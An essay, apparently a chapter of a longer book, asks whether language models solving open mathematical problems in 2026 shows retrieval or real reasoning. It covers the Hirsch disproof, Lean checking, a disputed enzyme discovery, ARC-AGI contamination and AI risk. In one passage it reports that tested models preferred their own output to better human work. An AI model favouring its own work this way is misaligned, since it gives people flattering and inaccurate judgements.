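Examiners can avoid leaked answers by asking questions that nobody has answered. A stored answer has to exist before the question arrives, so a model that solves an open problem can't have retrieved the whole solution, unless one existed that experts didn't know about. Open problems can appear in textbooks because there is no answer to leak, whereas Shieber's judge had to keep the test questions secret. In 2026 language models solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the solution.

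### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

One of these problems concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions, such as polygons in two and cubes in three. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. A cube has diameter 3 because its opposite corners are three edges apart and no pair is farther.

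In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the diameter is never greater than the number of facets minus the number of dimensions. The mathematician Francisco Santos gives these examples in a set of slides:

| Shape | Facets | Dimensions | Hirsch's limit | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Octahedron | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Dodecahedron | 12 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Ten-dimensional cube | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

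The question comes from linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits. Suppose a factory has limited steel and labour. Each limit is a flat boundary, and together the boundaries enclose a polytope of possible plans, with a best plan at one of its corners. The simplex method looks for that corner by moving along the edges from one corner to the next. If some corners are many edges apart, the search can take many steps.

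In 2010, Santos announced a 43-dimensional counterexample to Hirsch's conjecture. Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* reports that mathematicians have since found others with as few as 19 dimensions. But the known counterexamples exceeded the conjecture's limit only slightly, and Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* puts the excess at about 5%. Researchers therefore turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows any limit that grows polynomially with the numbers of facets and dimensions.

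Experts did not know whether even this was true. Huiberts, who works on linear programming, recalls that some expected it to be true and some false, and that most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes running a public collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it and did neither. As late as July 2026, Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, treated the question as open. ("Incoherent" is a technical term here, for a type of path.)

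On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a 57-page disproof written by an unreleased model. The disproof constructs a family of polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any fixed power of the number of facets. Whether the proposed limit for n facets is n² or n¹⁰⁰, a large enough member of the family exceeds it. This holds even if each step may cut across a low-dimensional face instead of following an edge, which Huiberts calls "remarkably strong".

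An AI system told Huiberts that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. Huiberts therefore sees little practical use for the result, and adds that real simplex programs use many tricks that the theory leaves out. The size also bears on the question of retrieval, because no computer could have built such shapes one at a time and measured them, so the disproof had to rest on a general argument.

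The answer "false" alone would be almost no evidence, since a coin toss would have given it half the time, but nobody could produce 57 pages of correct argument by chance.

### What a computer check establishes

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. In Lean, a proof-checking language, the author writes out the theorem and every step, and the program rejects any step that doesn't follow. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the Hirsch disproof comes with Lean code covering the refutation and the main bounds. Huiberts believed the result because of the Lean code,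 without having read the proof.

Someone still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A Lean expert can usually spot this kind of mistake quickly, though stating some theorems takes thousands of lines of definitions.

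Running the check can also be hard. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the Xena post describes an attempt to check it that ran out of memory. The check required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The proof assistant Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but a copied proof would pass as easily as a new one. The case against retrieval therefore also depends on whether the problem had already been solved.

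### Four thousand attempts

OpenAI had already released a much larger collection on October 6, 2026, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published nothing on more than nine out of ten of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

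OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. None of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 manuscripts did. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. Paper 194, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

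The low success rate shows that the model was far from solving every problem it was given, but it doesn't make retrieval a better explanation of the successes. If those were stored answers, the training data must have contained about two hundred solutions that specialists had overlooked. Two of the problems concern distances in networks, including networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. Le, who had studied both problems for more than a decade, wrote in *OpenAI Math Dump Hits My Home* (2026) that researchers had failed because they lacked a serious understanding of such distances. Le hoped to learn new techniques from the model's proofs.

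Most of the 372 October results were also general proofs. Only 78 were counterexamples, which can be very short. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes how, in July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refuted the 1939 Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample of 216 characters. A well-designed search might find something that short, but a long general proof is much harder to find by trying candidates.

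### Familiar ideas in new proofs

Even when nobody has written a proof before, a model could still retrieve the ideas for it. Leech and colleagues consider this possibility for the most celebrated October result, which concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing sliver at the edges. The model's 199-page proof excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side.

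Leech and colleagues quote one commenter's verdict on the proof's originality as "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers that remain after a series of exclusions, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving such a result without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. (Claude proved the whole hypothesis in November.) The model therefore combined largely familiar methods to prove a result that experts had thought out of reach.

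Tracing where a proof's ideas came from takes longer than checking its steps, and the Lean code for the Hirsch disproof doesn't show which ideas were borrowed and which were new. The model's training text probably included earlier work on the conjecture, since Kalai's collaboration took place on a public blog. That material could have supplied techniques and warnings about dead ends, but not the disproof itself.

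### The Copenhagen enzyme

Prior exposure is harder to rule out when the question isn't famous. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports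 that Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

If both of Anthropic's statements are true, Claude had no stored answer to retrieve, and the two teams may have found the same thing independently. If Mestre's guess is right, Claude deserves less credit for the discovery because humans helped it, not because it had memorized the answer. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because the evidence is in Anthropic's training records and the agents' instructions. An unfinished biological finding can stay in a laboratory's files for months, whereas a mathematician who had settled the Hirsch conjecture would have had every reason to announce it.

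### Chollet's stored programs

The computer scientist François Chollet's theory of language models allows for some success on new problems. In his December 2024 analysis of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, he described an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits and runs it on the new input. He argued that enough training data can give such a system any level of skill at familiar kinds of task, but that an unfamiliar task requires combining stored programs into a new one.

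Chollet had published a test of this ability in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, because enough practice data can make a system skilled at any one task. In the test, now called ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, which requires only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry. The organizers keep the puzzles used for scoring private.

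GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, and the much more capable GPT-4o scored about 5%. Then o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computation. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He suspected that it was searching through possible chains of reasoning, in effect writing a new program in words.

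Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, when the best models scored a few percent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. A third version replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules.

Keeping puzzles private prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on similar ones. OpenAI trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning used the test's usual colours for the digits 0 to 9, though the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC. Google's training data probably included a lot of ARC material. Such training makes a high score weaker evidence of the quick learning that Chollet wanted to measure.

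### Is recombination still lookup?

In Chollet's account, even ordinary models store programs that run on new inputs, so they are not lookup tables in the sense of Block's machine, which stores finished replies. They are more like Levesque's Book B, whose small table and four procedures give correct sums that nobody wrote down. A system that also assembles new programs is even less like Block's machine, and comes closer to the "abstract principles of problem solving" that Block thought intelligence might require.

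Every mathematical proof, including those by people, combines known theorems and rules of logic, so a critic who says the result is only old material rearranged has to specify how large the pieces are. Joining two long published arguments would be a modest achievement. If the pieces are single techniques, choosing among them is most of the work. A library of 1,000 techniques allows 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of twenty, and almost all of them prove nothing. A system that finds a useful sequence after a few hours must have some way of telling which combinations are promising, and a store of separate techniques does not contain that information.

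Whether this counts as intelligence depends partly on the definition. Under Chollet's definition, a system that needed far more practice than a person to reach the same skill would be less intelligent, even if its proofs were better.

### Reused ideas in everyday research

Models do much worse on research that can't be checked automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI describes giving six recent models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

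These results fit a recombining system with poor judgement better than they fit a table, which would have had no entries for Epoch AI's unpublished tasks. They also suggest a reason for the contrast with mathematics. A model can find a gap in a proof by rechecking the steps, and Lean can find it too. When a model drafts a research report, it has no comparable way to detect that the question was dull or that another approach would have worked better. If that explanation is right, the mathematical successes may not carry over to fields where good work is hard to recognize.

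### What scale contributed

These successes are also poor evidence that more parameters and more text alone are enough, because developers now train their best models with a great deal of reinforcement learning. This later stage of training favours outputs that people or a computer have judged good. Unlike training on text, reinforcement learning can reward a solution that nobody has written down.

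The models also do a lot of work after the question arrives. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But according to Leech and colleagues, each result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average, or very roughly between one and twenty million tokens. One million tokens is about the length of nine novels. The zeta-function result did not come from this standard procedure and probably took much more computing. Faisal notes that OpenAI did not disclose the prompt or computing time for the Hirsch disproof, or how much its researchers steered the work.

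Critics who said that scaling up text prediction would not be enough can cite all this as support, along with GPT-4o's score of 5% on the first ARC test after years of growth in parameters and data. But the addition of reinforcement learning and long computation doesn't support the claim that a language model is a store to which training only adds entries. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters that were trained on text, and the long computation uses those parameters. The October results all come from one model, so they don't show how much the size of the network matters. Testing that would require small and large models with the same training and the same time to answer.

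### Danger without understanding

Searle could accept these proofs and still deny that the model understood them. Several writers on AI risk consider that question irrelevant to safety. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark writes that if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car has experiences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger lies in competence. In his example, someone who has worked out from a program's code that running it would lead to disaster has no reason to change the prediction on learning that the program is conscious.

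The difference between retrieving and working things out matters for safety. The makers of a lookup table could in principle find and delete every harmful entry, leaving it nothing harmful to return. Nobody can do this with a system that produces solutions its makers have never seen. The same ability that finds an unknown proof might find an unknown weakness in a bank's software, and a thief could exploit that weakness whether or not the system understands what a bank is.

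A lack of understanding might make a system less dangerous if it caused the system to fail in unfamiliar situations, as Marcus expects. It might also cause accidents if people relied on the system in those situations. Testers can look for these failures by giving the system tasks that nobody has set before, without having to agree on what understanding is.
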